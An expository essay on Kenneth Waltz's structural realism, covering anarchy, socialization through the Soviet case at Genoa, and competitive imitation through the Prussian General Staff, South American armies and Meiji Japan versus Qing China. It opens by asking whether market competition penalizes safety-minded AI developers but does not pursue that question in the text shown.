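# How anarchy shapes states through socialization and competitive selection, and whether markets select against cautious AI developers

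## Anarchy, structure and the analogy between states and firms

Structural realism, or neorealism, is a theory of international relations that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979 in *Theory of International Politics*. It holds that many recurring patterns in world politics, such as wars, arms races and coalitions against states that grow too strong, come from the absence of a government above states. Earlier writers had attributed these patterns to human nature or to the character of particular governments. Much of Waltz's argument rests on a comparison with business firms. He argued that states that conduct themselves badly lose ground or disappear, as badly run firms do, and that the conduct of the more successful ones comes to prevail.

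Critics have long doubted Waltz's analogy between states and firms, chiefly because states so seldom disappear. The analogy can also be applied to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which Waltz did not have in mind. These companies compete in markets, and if competition shapes what firms do, it may put those that spend time and money on safety at a disadvantage. Judging whether it does, and whether its effect is stronger than that of anarchy on states, first requires knowing what Waltz claimed.

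### Anarchy and structure

Anarchy, in this literature, is the absence of a common government above the actors. Anarchy can be orderly. Two neighbouring states that have had a century of peace, trade and treaties still live under anarchy, because neither can call on a higher authority to make the other keep its word. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, defined anarchy as the lack of a central monopoly of legitimate force.

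Under anarchy, states must rely on self-help, meaning that each must see to its own security. That alone can produce hostility. One government buys weapons for defence, its neighbour sees them as a threat and arms in turn, and the first government takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even if neither government wants war or power for its own sake. Waltz disagreed here with Hans Morgenthau, the foremost realist of the previous generation, who had put much of the blame on the human desire for power.

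Structure is the arrangement of a system's parts, regardless of their internal characteristics, which for states include ideology, form of government and the temperament of leaders. Waltz defined it by the principle that orders the system (anarchy among states, hierarchy within them) and by the distribution of capabilities, such as wealth and military strength, across the units. His 1979 definition also included the division of functions among the units, but this is not needed for international politics because states all perform much the same tasks. As long as anarchy persists, only the distribution of capabilities can vary, and Waltz treated a change in the number of great powers as a change of structure.

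In the 1988 essay, he compares two crises to argue that the number of great powers affects how far a state must support its allies. In 1914, Europe had several great powers, and Germany would have stood alone in the middle of the continent if Austria-Hungary had collapsed. So when Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow. In 1956, Britain and France tried to force American support in much the same way, by presenting their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal as an accomplished fact. The United States disowned the venture and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. It could do so because, in a world of two great powers, its security did not depend on either ally.

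Waltz kept the definition spare because he thought the internal qualities of states, which other writers had used to explain war, could not be the whole explanation. States with every kind of economy, custom and creed have fought wars, and so have tribes, empires and street gangs. Many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced alliances, and many blame the Second on the failure to build an alliance that could have corrected an imbalance. Waltz reasoned that if war recurs despite such different supposed causes, part of its cause must be something the cases share. This inference is suggestive but not conclusive, because different causes can produce the same effect, as many illnesses cause fever. It does give a reason to look at what the cases have in common, and all of them lacked an effective authority over the parties.

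It also raises the question of how a structure, which is only an arrangement, can cause anything. Waltz accepted that only actors act, but argued in 1979 that structure affects them indirectly, through socialization and competition. Socialization is the process by which dealing with others brings an actor's conduct into line with the common practice of the group. In competition, some conduct brings gains and other conduct brings losses, and actors who do badly must change their ways or fall behind. Both processes narrow the variety of conduct, and neither requires anyone to intend that result.

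### The market analogy

Waltz made the second route plausible by explaining why shoe stores cluster. Stores in good locations attract more customers, while stores in poor ones attract fewer and close, so the survivors end up near each other. A political scientist might infer that a law dictates where the stores may stand, or that their owners have read the economists on location, but neither is necessary. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) quotes the book's phrase for what owners can do, which is "blunder along". What Waltz called the market selector then separates those who happen to run their business sensibly from the others.

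Rulers, likewise, need not understand the balance of power. A state tends to keep or improve its position if its ruler's policy happens to suit the circumstances, and to suffer if it doesn't. In Rendall's summary, Waltz expected the states that flourished to be those that put expedience ahead of ideology, limited their dependence on others and declined to cooperate where their partners would gain more.

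This way of reasoning was then almost thirty years old. In the second quarter of the twentieth century, economists had found problems with the assumption that firms rationally maximize profit. Several people usually share a firm's decisions, managers want other things besides profit, and in markets with few sellers it was doubtful that anyone could work out the marginal costs and revenues on which the theory depended. Rendall points out that students of international politics met the same difficulty two decades later, as more of them came to doubt that governments were unitary or rational. Theorists in both fields responded by relying more on the environment and less on the decision-maker in their explanations.

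The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the argument its fullest early form. He started from his colleague Gerhard Tintner's objection that "maximizing profit" makes no sense under uncertainty, because each action has a distribution of possible results and the distributions of different actions overlap. One plan may offer a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of heavy loss. A manager can prefer one distribution to another, but cannot pick in advance the action that will turn out most profitable. To stay in business, however, a firm needs only positive profits. It earns them by being better than its actual rivals, however poor they are, just as the fastest runner in Alchian's example wins a race even if everybody is loafing. Whether the firm got ahead by reasoning or luck makes no difference.

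To show how much an observer can predict even when the actors have no foresight, he imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Someone who knows which road that is can say with confidence where traffic will continue, although none of the travellers knew. If the gasoline moves to another road, traffic shifts without anyone picking a new route, because drivers who had been stranded there start moving again.

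Alchian's example about wages is closer to real economics. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says he has kept his workforce the same. Firms that already used little labour relative to capital now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls. An economist can predict this change in the industry even though no individual firm has changed. Alchian did not think real businesses were so passive. He first left all purpose out of the model to see how much the environment could do by itself, then added imitation and trial and error.

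Stephen Enke, whose criticism Alchian acknowledged in his first footnote, used houseflies to make a similar point in 1951, in a passage that Rendall reproduces. On a cold night, the flies inside a warm house survive while equally clever flies die outside, so nobody credits the survivors with unusual intelligence. Entrepreneurs who survive have likewise taken a course that was good enough, for whatever reason. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave *as if* they rationally sought the highest expected returns and had all the information they needed to do so. Firms that behave this way prosper and expand, while others tend to lose resources. An economist may therefore assume that firms maximize returns, as a summary of the conditions for survival, without believing that any businessman makes the calculations.

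These claims differ in strength. Alchian and Enke said that surviving firms were good enough to outlast the competition they faced, while Friedman said that one could treat them as though they had found the best policy. Alchian doubted that selection would lead firms to the best policy, since it can only work on actions that somebody has tried. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of his early intellectual life, mainstream economists nevertheless prize his article as a defence of maximization, while evolutionary economists prize it as a revival of their approach. The study also traces his concern with uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation.

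If only the weaker claim is true, a great power can pursue foolish policies for decades, provided that its rivals are no wiser or it is much stronger than they are. An analyst could infer from a state's survival that its policy was close to the best available only if the stronger claim were true. Waltz's argument requires only the weaker claim, which itself holds only where the conditions for selection are present.

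*Theory of International Politics* cites none of the three economists. Rendall notes this but still calls their influence unmistakable, and he suggests that their logic reached Waltz indirectly. He points out that Waltz pairs competition with socialization much as Alchian pairs survival with imitation, that both writers disclaim any ability to predict what a single actor will do, and that Waltz's prose resembles Friedman's. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes a reasonable case against commentators who have assumed that Waltz borrowed the textbook theory of the firm. Waltz later blurred the distinction himself in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), where he described neoclassical economics as assuming that people maximize profit, with the market eliminating those who fail to conform.

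### Outcomes and foreign policies

Alchian predicted the composition of an industry without predicting what each firm would do. Waltz similarly distinguished a theory of international politics from a theory of foreign policy. A theory of foreign policy has to explain what governments do and why governments in similar positions respond differently to the same pressure. His own theory was meant to explain the pressures governments face, the range of outcomes to expect from a given structure, and how different kinds of conduct are likely to fare. He thought he no more needed a theory of foreign policy than an economist who explains markets needs to explain how each firm makes its decisions.

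The theory leads us to expect that wars will recur and that balances of power will form repeatedly, whether or not anybody wants them. It does not explain particular wars, whose causes lie in the situation, characters and dealings of the states involved. Nor does it predict which government will join a coalition late or misjudge its enemy. Waltz allowed that some inferences about behaviour are possible, because a state's conduct becomes more predictable the more tightly circumstances constrain it. He seems to have doubted that a general theory of foreign policy could exist, because there is no limit to the number of relevant variables when one studies particular states.

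The restriction rules out a great deal of evidence against the theory. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, observes that a reckless act by a great power does not contradict the theory, because the theory does not cover such acts. Evidence against it would have to be of another kind, such as reckless conduct that repeatedly went unpunished or bids for domination that met no resistance.

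### Doing without rational actors

Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, calls a state rational if it pays attention to its surroundings and thinks intelligently about how to survive in them, weighing the likely reactions of others and the long-term effects of its choices. Such a state can still guess wrong, because it never has complete information. Waltz denied that his theory assumed rationality in this sense, and at a 2008 conference in his honour he admitted that he did not like the word. He did assume that states want to survive, though they may be very bad at it.

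Waltz had good historical reason to deny that his theory required great powers to calculate well. He held that a bid for domination provokes the other powers to combine, so a sensible state would not make one. Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all did, and each case would have counted against a theory that assumed good calculation. Because his theory relied on selection instead, he could accept that governments are often foolish and predict only that foolishness tends to harm them.

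Many later realists did assume that states act rationally. For Mearsheimer, the advantage is that a single theory can then explain both what great powers do and what results. Bismarck's three wars between 1864 and 1870, for instance, had a nationalist motive but also made strategic sense, because the Germany that emerged was stronger than the Prussia it replaced. A theory that assumes rationality can allow for some blunders as long as they are exceptions. Mearsheimer also objects to Waltz that international outcomes depend largely on the actions of the great powers, so it is hard to see how a theory that cannot predict those actions can reliably predict their results.

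This objection goes too far as a general principle, since the traffic out of Chicago is predictable even though no driver's choice is. It has more force against Waltz. Alchian's forecast relies on there being thousands of travellers, most of whom soon run out of fuel. There are only a handful of great powers at any time, so one government's blunder may itself be the outcome that needs explaining, and there are too few other cases to average it out. Waltz can meet the objection only if the penalties for bad policy are fairly reliable and arrive soon enough to matter.

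Rationalists also face a problem, Rendall argues, because selection might explain why states behave as if they were rational, but without it there is little reason to expect that they are. Rulers' interests diverge from those of their states, and governments have acted from honour, ideology, economic interest and personal whim. In the fifth century BC the small island of Melos defied Athens, and the Athenians destroyed it. This is an anomaly for anyone who believes that states rationally maximize their security, but for Waltz it is merely a case of imprudence and its consequences. Rendall adds that Waltz himself sometimes seemed to slip into the rationalist view. This is easy to understand, because if governments do not calculate well, socialization and competition have to produce the regularities in state behaviour by themselves, even though few states now die.

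## Socialization: how dealing with others pulls states toward common conduct

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz begins his account of socialization with just two parties. A acts on B, which changes B slightly, and B then acts back on A and changes A too. His example is George and Martha, the quarrelling couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* Each provokes the other, but their two characters do not fully explain the quarrel. Together they have also created a game that shapes what both do and that neither can control alone.

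Larger groups have norms as well. Waltz noted that people in a crowd do things they would not do alone. More settled groups praise members who conform and ridicule those who don't, until they either conform or leave. Either way, the remaining group is more uniform. Waltz concluded that the members of a society differ more than their behaviour does. The comparison with states is imperfect in one respect, because a state cannot move away from its neighbours, though a few have tried to shut them out.

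Many commentators also count the copying of successful rivals as socialization. One is the political scientist Alexander Wendt, a leading advocate of constructivism, the view that shared ideas do more than material forces to shape what states want and do. His *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) treats imitation and social learning as two forms of "cultural selection", which he equates with Waltz's socialization. Waltz himself puts the spread of the Prussian military staff system under competition, and turns to socialization only afterwards, when he discusses conformity to common international practice. His distinction is not perfectly clean, because his sketch of group life includes leaders whom others emulate. Still, a government that reorganizes its army on the model of a recent victor is copying a success, whereas one that exchanges ambassadors because all governments do so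 is conforming to a custom, whether or not that custom has ever helped a state win a war.

### Soviet diplomacy from 1917 to Genoa

Waltz knew that confirming examples are easy to find, so he looked for a state that conformed even though it would have preferred not to for internal reasons. He chose Soviet Russia. Leon Trotsky, its first commissar for foreign affairs, reportedly said that he would issue some revolutionary proclamations and then shut up shop. Less than five years later, Soviet delegates sat with European governments at the Genoa Conference of 1922, which was meant to revive the continent's economy. In Waltz's telling, Lenin advised Trotsky's successor, Georgii Chicherin, to "avoid big words" before the conference, and Chicherin came away with a treaty with Germany.

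*When the Soviet Union Entered World Politics* (Jacobson, 1994) describes a Bolshevik leadership that expected revolution to spread across Europe and make ordinary relations between states unnecessary. It also believed that the revolution in Russia could not survive alone. The German army forced the first retreat in March 1918, when the Bolsheviks signed a separate peace at Brest-Litovsk with a government they had hoped to see overthrown. Civil war, foreign intervention and a naval blockade followed. Communist risings in Munich and Hungary failed in 1919, and Polish forces drove the Red Army back from Warsaw in 1920. From December 1920, whenever Lenin spoke of world revolution, he said it would not come soon.

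By then Russia badly needed things that only its enemies could supply. Lenin told a congress in December 1920 that without foreign locomotives, machines and electrical equipment the country might be unable to restore its industry. A trade agreement with Britain followed in March 1921. That year's famine, centred on the Volga, was among the worst in modern history, and the American Relief Administration was feeding 10 million people at the peak of its work. The Allied governments would extend credit only if Russia accepted the foreign debts of earlier regimes, which the Bolsheviks had cancelled. On 28 October 1921, Chicherin offered to recognize the tsars' prewar debts as part of a settlement that would bring economic aid and full recognition of the Soviet government. The pressure to conform is unusually easy to see in this case because the other governments had stated their conditions.

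### Changed aims or changed manners?

Lenin's papers confirm Waltz's anecdote in substance. Chicherin's draft of his opening speech for Genoa referred to violent revolution and new world wars as inevitable. In *Amendments and Remarks to the Draft Declaration of The Soviet Delegation*, dictated by telephone on 23 March 1922 and published in 1964, Lenin ordered both passages removed because such "frightful words" would help Russia's opponents. He wanted the delegates to say only that Communists did not share the views of pacifists but, "having come here as merchants", would support attempts at peaceful settlement. He also wanted the speech to mention "systems of property". Chicherin used that phrase twice in the speech he gave on 10 April (*Chicherin's Opening Speech at Genoa*, 1922). He offered foreigners land, timber and mining concessions and disclaimed any intention of making propaganda,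 but still described the Soviet system as a new order coming into being.

In private, Lenin said that the politeness was meant to weaken the other side. Chicherin had complained that he had cursed petty-bourgeois illusions all his life, and now the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was making him invent some in his old age. In his *Letter to G. V. Chicherin and Assignment to Secretaries*, written on 16 February 1922 and published in 1965, Lenin replied that no one had ever denied that the party could use pacifists "to soften up the enemy". A month later Chicherin had produced a pacifist programme that delighted Lenin. In his *Letter to G. V. Chicherin* of 14 March, first published in part in 1945, Lenin called the approach "genteel" and predicted that it would help demoralize the other side. The Communists would keep their own programme and, as businessmen, support the bourgeois pacifists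 even if the odds against them were 10,000 to 1. Courtesy had not become a habit, either. When the Italian government postponed the conference in late February, Lenin proposed an "insolent and mocking" note in reply.

Waltz's claim was about conduct, and his test called for a state that conformed against its own inclinations. Lenin's contempt for the pacifist programme in these letters is strong evidence that socialization had not changed his beliefs, and it shows that Soviet Russia was such a state. It also limits what another government could safely have inferred from Chicherin's speech, since a state that has changed only its conduct may change back when it no longer needs to conform.

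Historians have disagreed about Soviet priorities, as distinct from Soviet manners and ultimate aims. As Jacobson describes the debate, scholars influenced by Cold War models treated normal diplomacy as a façade that the Bolsheviks meant to keep up only until revolution destroyed capitalism everywhere. Later research suggests that between 1917 and 1921 the survival of the revolution in Russia became Lenin's chief concern in foreign affairs, and that Soviet security came to depend on preserving the European status quo. The letters are compatible with both views. The later view fits Soviet policy as a whole better, even though Moscow kept supporting revolutionaries in Germany, England and China during the 1920s, with disastrous results.

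It is less clear that dealing with other states caused the new priorities. A government under no outside pressure to conform would have drawn much the same lesson from failed risings abroad and rebellion at home. Lenin's theory had also left room for diplomacy before he took power. He expected capitalism to break down in one or several countries first, so socialist and capitalist states would coexist for a time. Cutler argues that Soviet diplomacy also adapted lessons in power politics from imperial Russia, and that single-factor explanations are futile. The Bolsheviks were therefore a somewhat easier case for Waltz's theory than he suggested. The influence of other states is clearest in conduct they could observe and reward, such as the wording of speeches and the offer on debts.

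Conformity had limits even at Genoa. The Soviet delegation refused the Allied demands on debts and property unless the other side accepted reciprocity, and the talks broke off. In a statement that the US State Department has published, the delegation defended the cancellation of debts by pointing out that more than one government at the conference had repudiated its own. The delegation refused to conform, but it justified its refusal by precedent, as any foreign ministry might have done.

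The treaty with Germany, signed at nearby Rapallo on 16 April, shows the revolutionary state influencing an established one. The two governments restored diplomatic relations and waived their claims for war costs and damage. Germany also gave up compensation for property that the Soviets had taken from its citizens, provided that Russia paid no other country for similar losses. Germany had accepted a central part of the revolution to gain a partner, much as one would expect from Waltz's story of A and B. The Bolsheviks meanwhile took up some great-power habits they had denounced. In 1917 they had published the tsar's secret treaties to discredit secret diplomacy. In *The International Situation and the Red Army*, Trotsky dismisses talk of a secret military agreement with Germany as obvious nonsense, but according to an editor's note, the two armies had been collaborating secretly since 1921.

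### Involvement and the pace of conformity

Waltz also wrote that nonconformist states come into line at a pace set by how involved they are in the system. He called this claim testable but did not explain how to measure involvement or conformity.

Some of the Soviet chronology supports Waltz's claim. The Allies lifted their blockade in January 1920, and Russia's foreign trade that year was ten times its 1919 level, though still only one per cent of its prewar level. Peace treaties with Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia came between February and August, and Chicherin began to speak of peaceful coexistence with other governments, whatever their character. But the Red Army also marched on Warsaw that summer. And the Bolsheviks had signed the treaty of Brest-Litovsk within five months of taking power, when they were almost entirely isolated and a German army was advancing on them. Waltz's claim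 fits these events only if involvement means exposure to what others can do or withhold, with the amount of contact mattering less.

Some evidence from inside the Soviet government also suggests this effect, since the people who dealt most with foreigners seemed readiest to accommodate them. In January 1922 Chicherin asked whether Russia might, in return for sizeable compensation, make a small amendment to its constitution if the Americans insisted on representative institutions. Lenin wrote "This is madness!!" beside the suggestion and wanted Chicherin sent to a sanatorium. In May, reports from Genoa raised fears in Moscow that Chicherin and his colleague Maxim Litvinov would concede more than their instructions allowed. According to an editorial note to Lenin's papers, the Politburo ordered a telegram categorically demanding that they follow the directive. Negotiating with foreigners may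 have made the two men more accommodating. But Chicherin was a diplomat's son who had worked in the tsarist foreign ministry, so he probably brought some of his manners to the job.

A more serious difficulty is that conformity can cause involvement as well as result from it. The Soviets moderated their conduct to get trade and recognition, and each concession made further contact easier. Isolated states raise the same problem. Wendt mentions Albania and Burma, which dealt with other states so little that some writers called them autistic. Their isolation fits Waltz's claim, but rulers who do not want to conform have a good reason to close the border. A better test would compare newcomers whose exposure depended on something they did not choose, such as location between two great powers.

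### Pressure, roles and identities

Waltz gives the simplest explanation of why states conform. A state that behaves in ways others reject loses their help or faces greater danger. Most governments eventually decide to avoid this by adopting the common practice, whether or not they approve of it.

Cameron Thies thinks this leaves out how newcomers learn what others expect of them. In *The United States, Israel and the Search for International Order*, he argues that established states guide new ones into roles such as ally, regional power or peacekeeper. He takes the idea of a role from social psychology, where it means a position that carries expectations about how its holder will behave. His main cases are the United States and Israel, including the roles that other states did not let them adopt. In later work on rising powers, Thies considers roles alongside growing material strength. His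 approach is more ambitious than Waltz's, since it is meant to explain the foreign policies of particular states. It therefore needs careful handling, because an analyst who knows what a state did can usually find a role to match. The evidence is most persuasive when other governments name the role beforehand and reward or punish the newcomer accordingly. The Allied terms of 1921 come close to this, since they offered Russia credits if it would behave as a debtor, and Lenin's delegates then presented themselves as merchants.

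Wendt is mainly concerned with how deeply a state has absorbed a norm. A state may comply because it is forced to, because it benefits, or because it regards the norm as legitimate. Its conduct can look the same in all three cases until circumstances change. A state that complies under force will break the norm once the force is gone, and one that complies for gain will break it when the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. A state that accepts the norm as legitimate has made it part of its idea of what kind of state it is, and will resist giving it up. By this scheme, the Bolsheviks signed at Brest-Litovsk under force and used moderate language at Genoa for gain. Lenin's letters all but rule out legitimacy as his own reason for complying, but they date from the regime's first five years and provide little evidence of whether officials who grew up with embassies and treaties came to take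 them for granted.

Wendt begins his account of deeper change by distinguishing simple learning, in which a state finds better ways of getting what it already wants, from complex learning, in which its wants and its view of itself change too. Complex learning works through what sociologists call reflected appraisals. A state comes to see itself as the states that matter to it seem to see it, and those it depends on matter most. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a state that others treat as an enemy is likely to learn to be one. Jacobson reports that the years of civil war and foreign intervention confirmed the Bolsheviks' belief that the leading capitalist powers were fundamentally hostile. This is what Wendt's mechanism would produce, although the Bolsheviks had held that belief before anyone intervened.

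A determined newcomer can also change the group. Wendt cites revolutionary France and Hitler's Germany, which rejected the existing restraints on war and compelled their neighbours to fight on the same terms. Waltz's account allows for such cases, since it holds that two interacting parties always change each other, but they show that socialization can narrow the range of conduct by spreading the newcomer's practice instead of the older one.

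### Does socialization presuppose a society?

Wendt's main objection is that Waltz's theory does not justify his use of the word "socialization". Socialization means bringing someone into conformity with norms, which are shared ideas about proper conduct. Neither element of Waltz's structure, anarchy or the distribution of capabilities, is a shared idea. Waltz could speak of norms only by treating them as regular patterns of behaviour, and Wendt replies that dogs also behave in regular patterns, yet nobody calls the result a society. Admitting norms in the full sense would add something to the system that Waltz's definition of structure leaves out. Without them, it is hard to say how socialization differs from responding to rewards and penalties.

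Waltz could appeal to an older sociological tradition. Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, reads him as a follower of Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who held that people create a reality with properties of its own when they associate. What Durkheim called social facts exist outside individuals, constrain them, and cannot be changed by anyone's will alone. On this reading, the system can constrain a state that shares none of its neighbours' beliefs, as it constrained Lenin. This does not fully answer Wendt's objection, though, because many of Durkheim's social facts were themselves collective beliefs and moral rules.

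Realists can best reply that diplomatic norms exist but are not part of the system's structure. These norms grow out of dealings between states and change over time, and theorists of the system can take them as given. An economist can predict that a foreign merchant will accept the local currency without having a theory of why the country uses that one. Similarly, Waltz could say that states that need one another will learn the prevailing customs, whatever those are. At Genoa, the Soviet delegation adopted much of the language of European diplomacy without believing in it, which supports this reply.

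Socialization is a better explanation of why states conform than of what they conform to. The Allies withheld credits partly because they believed that a government inherits its predecessor's debts, and that belief does not follow from anarchy or from any distribution of power. Capabilities may help explain who insisted on the rule, since Germany, defeated and isolated, was willing to waive its claims and the victors were not. But they don't explain the rule itself, so an analyst who wants to predict how a newcomer will behave must know the customs of the time as well as the distribution of power.

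The reply also implies that socialization has little effect of its own. If states conform only to avoid the disadvantages of nonconformity, the pull toward common practice depends on how much they need others' help or fear others' power. Waltz seems to have accepted this, since he attributed the change in Soviet diplomacy to the pressures of competition.

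## Imitation of successful rivals

Competition can change how states behave without eliminating any of them, because governments can see which rivals do well and copy them. Waltz expected this above all in military affairs. Any serious quarrel between states may end in war, so each has a reason to keep up with the others militarily. He held that rivals copy the military innovations of the most capable and inventive state, so that the great powers' weapons and even their strategies come to look alike.

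Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, describe imitation as a loop. One state finds a better way to generate power. A second copies it to keep a gap from opening, then looks for an improvement of its own, which the first copies. States also have reason to copy because, as the American political scientist Barry Posen (2022) points out in *Hypotheses on the implications of the Ukraine-Russia war*, innovation is hard and risky, whereas a proven practice has already worked for somebody. Alchian similarly suspected that firms' customary mark-ups and orthodox accounting rules were largely copies of past successes, and that firms sometimes innovate by accident when they copy badly.

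Waltz also argues that states that don't copy their successful rivals fall behind and expose themselves to danger. In a 1993 article, Posen went further, writing that "those who fail to imitate are unlikely to survive". A great power's drop to the second rank would support Waltz's claim but not Posen's, which requires that states disappear.

### The Prussian General Staff

Waltz's example was the Prussian General Staff, a body of trained officers who planned and coordinated the operations of an army too large for one commander to run. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, it had specialized groups, such as one for railways, and officers skilled at finding military uses for new technology. Every general in command of an army had a chief of staff, who could appeal if he disliked the general's plans. Staff officers also returned regularly to ordinary regiments to stay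 in touch with the troops. Prussia used this system when it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

According to Waltz, the major continental powers and Japan soon copied the system, while Britain and the United States did not because they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. This explanation is reasonable because the sea protected both countries from the armies that worried the others. Both eventually created general staffs. The United States did so in 1903, after a badly organized war with Spain, and Britain began in 1904, after early defeats by the Boers in South Africa. Their delay fits Waltz's account as long as we can tell that a state is outside the arena from something other than the delay, such as the lack of a land border with a great power. Otherwise, one could explain any state's failure to copy by saying it was outside the arena.

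### Nationalism and the mass army

Posen's 1993 article, *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power*, applied the idea to a much larger change. Posen defines a mass army as one that can keep up its numbers through heavy losses because the state goes on calling up and training more men. Revolutionary France built the first one in the 1790s. Posen writes that it "depended ultimately upon a political revolution" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *War and Nationalism*, 2015). The revolution's ideology stressed the equality and community of all Frenchmen, and men who thought of the war as their own would fight in loose formations where officers could not watch them.

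France's enemies could not copy its army without also copying some of its nationalism. Posen argued that governments therefore set out to create nationalism, largely through compulsory schools that taught children to read a standard national language. He traced this process in France and Prussia from the French Revolution to the First World War. Each country borrowed from the other after a defeat, as the theory would predict. Prussia reformed its army after Napoleon crushed it in 1806, and France expanded both conscription and schooling after Prussia's victory in 1870.

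*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* offers a different explanation. Using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, it finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilized. Armies grew when railways made it possible to move and supply them, and large armies became less desirable in the late twentieth century, when weapons could strike precisely from a distance. If this is right, armies may have grown at the same time without states copying each other much, just as pedestrians all open their umbrellas when it rains. The finding weakens Posen's account of the size of armies more than his account of nationalism, since railways would not have made conscripts more willing to fight. It also means that similarity alone is poor evidence of imitation, so an analyst has to show that one government studied another and acted on what it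 saw.

### Argentina, Brazil and Chile

João Resende-Santos looked for such evidence in the archives of Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which had nothing to fear from Prussia. His book, *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), examines why they rebuilt their armies on European models. The historian Andrew Kirkendall, whose review of the book appears in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), agrees that the defeat of the much-admired French made these countries want to copy Prussia. They had already taken their naval practices from Britain. Kirkendall thinks the book's main achievement is showing that each government acted largely out of fear of the other two.

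The sequence of events supports this. Chile began copying Prussia's army in the 1880s. Resende-Santos (2009) reports in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* that Argentina kept relying on its old army for a decade, and not for financial reasons. By 1896 its war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, was warning that a country could no longer improvise armies as it had in the past, and in 1898 the journalist Ernesto Quesada complained of Argentine "negligence" in the face of the "Chilean hordes". According to the historian Elizabeth White, a German mission arrived in 1899 to set up military schools and train the officer corps. Argentina thus copied Prussia because Chile had, as Waltz's theory implies. But Argentina took ten years to respond to a rival across a long land border, so competitive pressure can act quite slowly.

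Copying an army is also harder than deciding to copy it. *Moderating Diffusion (2015)* examines the same three countries' attempts to adopt German doctrine. It argues that because much of a foreign way of fighting cannot be observed from outside, an army has to get that knowledge from the innovator, and powerful officers who dislike the change can restrict the flow of information. The study therefore predicts that a doctrine will take hold where resistance within the armed forces is slight, and will arrive diluted or not at all where resistance is strong. If so, two governments that feel equally threatened and make the same decision may end up with different armies.

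It is hard to judge whether the reforms made the three states stronger, because they never fought one another afterwards. The closest test was Chile's civil war of 1891, in which Emil Körner, the German officer who had been training the army, sided with Congress and helped it win. Reforms that make an army more capable can also make the state harder to govern. Kirkendall writes that changes introduced by civilian governments weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run, and White sees the Argentine army's friendship with Germany as culminating in the coup of 1943.

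### Japan and China under the same threat

Jeffrey Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, asked why states facing similar dangers copy to different degrees. He attributed the difference to what he called state power, a government's ability to extract and mobilize resources from its society. It depends on institutions, and also on nationalism and ideology, which can persuade people to pay and serve. External threat gives a state a reason to copy a leading power or to counter it with an innovation, while state power affects which of these it can do. He illustrated the argument with six great powers over three centuries, and claimed only that the cases made his hypotheses plausible.

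The sharpest contrast among the six is between Japan and China. *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro 2012) describes how Dutch and Chinese ships brought Japan the news that Britain had beaten China in the First Opium War, which shocked the Japanese elite. American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry forced Japan open in 1853. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled for two and a half centuries, could not defend the country, and samurai from two domains overthrew it in 1867–68 in the name of Emperor Meiji. The new leaders spent the next twenty years methodically copying European military, political and technological practice. China's Qing dynasty also attempted reforms, which prolonged its rule until 1911 but did not halt the country's relative decline.

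Japan overtook China despite starting with fewer resources. Haym and Motin point out that China had more people, wealth and soldiers, and that its state reached further into society, whereas Japan consisted of some 260 largely self-governing domains. China also shared land borders with expanding empires. But Japan abolished the domains, taxed landholders directly and introduced conscription in 1873, and the new army put down the samurai rebellions of the following years. Japan then defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. China's annual revenue was about 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and had barely risen by 1890. The court feared that higher land taxes would cause revolts and that local officials would keep the money. When it imposed surcharges, provincial administrators offset them with informal reductions.

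These fiscal details support Taliaferro, but Japan did not begin with a strong central state. Its leaders had to create the state power that made large-scale copying possible, and Haym and Motin try to explain why they were willing to. They argue that old practices are ingrained in the leaders and officials of a state that has long dominated its region, while a state used to weakness gives up its old practices more quickly. In the 1860s the prevailing view at the Chinese court was still that China could beat the Europeans if it really wished to. The court did not allow railways until 1889, and conservatives ended the reforms of 1898 with a coup after about a hundred days.

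Their argument is persuasive about these two countries, but it rests on a single pair whose outcomes were known in advance. They also treat leaders' and officials' resistance to new practices as part of the evidence that old ones were embedded, although embeddedness is meant to explain that resistance. Using a state's past rank avoids this circularity because researchers can observe it beforehand, so they could test the idea properly on more cases. The Qing collapse also suggests that reform can be dangerous. In 1905 the court abolished the traditional civil service examinations and lost one of its few means of influence over provincial elites, who no longer needed its approval to advance. The dynasty fell six years later.

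### Conditions for learning

Japan's success does not establish that copying generally makes states more effective, and the political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that it does. He and Andrew Phillips have pointed to the Mughal Empire, which did not adopt the technology and organization of the European enclaves on India's coast. Haym and Motin reply that a huge empire had little reason to imitate a few trading posts, since large European conquests inland came only in the second half of the eighteenth century. Their reply is fair, but it implies that a better practice may exist nearby for generations before a shock makes anyone want to adopt it.

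Sharman argues more broadly that organizations can be expected to learn well only when feedback is frequent, the environment changes slowly, causes are clear, incentives are strong, and the organization can carry out reform. Firms usually meet these conditions better than states do, but their advantage is much larger for some conditions than for others.

An army may wait a generation to find out whether it is any good, whereas a shop sees its sales every day. Prussia, for example, fought no other great power between 1815 and 1866. Governments can also learn by watching other people's wars, and Posen says that great powers and threatened small ones do so carefully, though they sometimes misinterpret what they see. Firms also find it hard to learn about rare events. A bank can profit for years from a risk that ruins it in the next crisis, and until then its rivals will be tempted to copy it.

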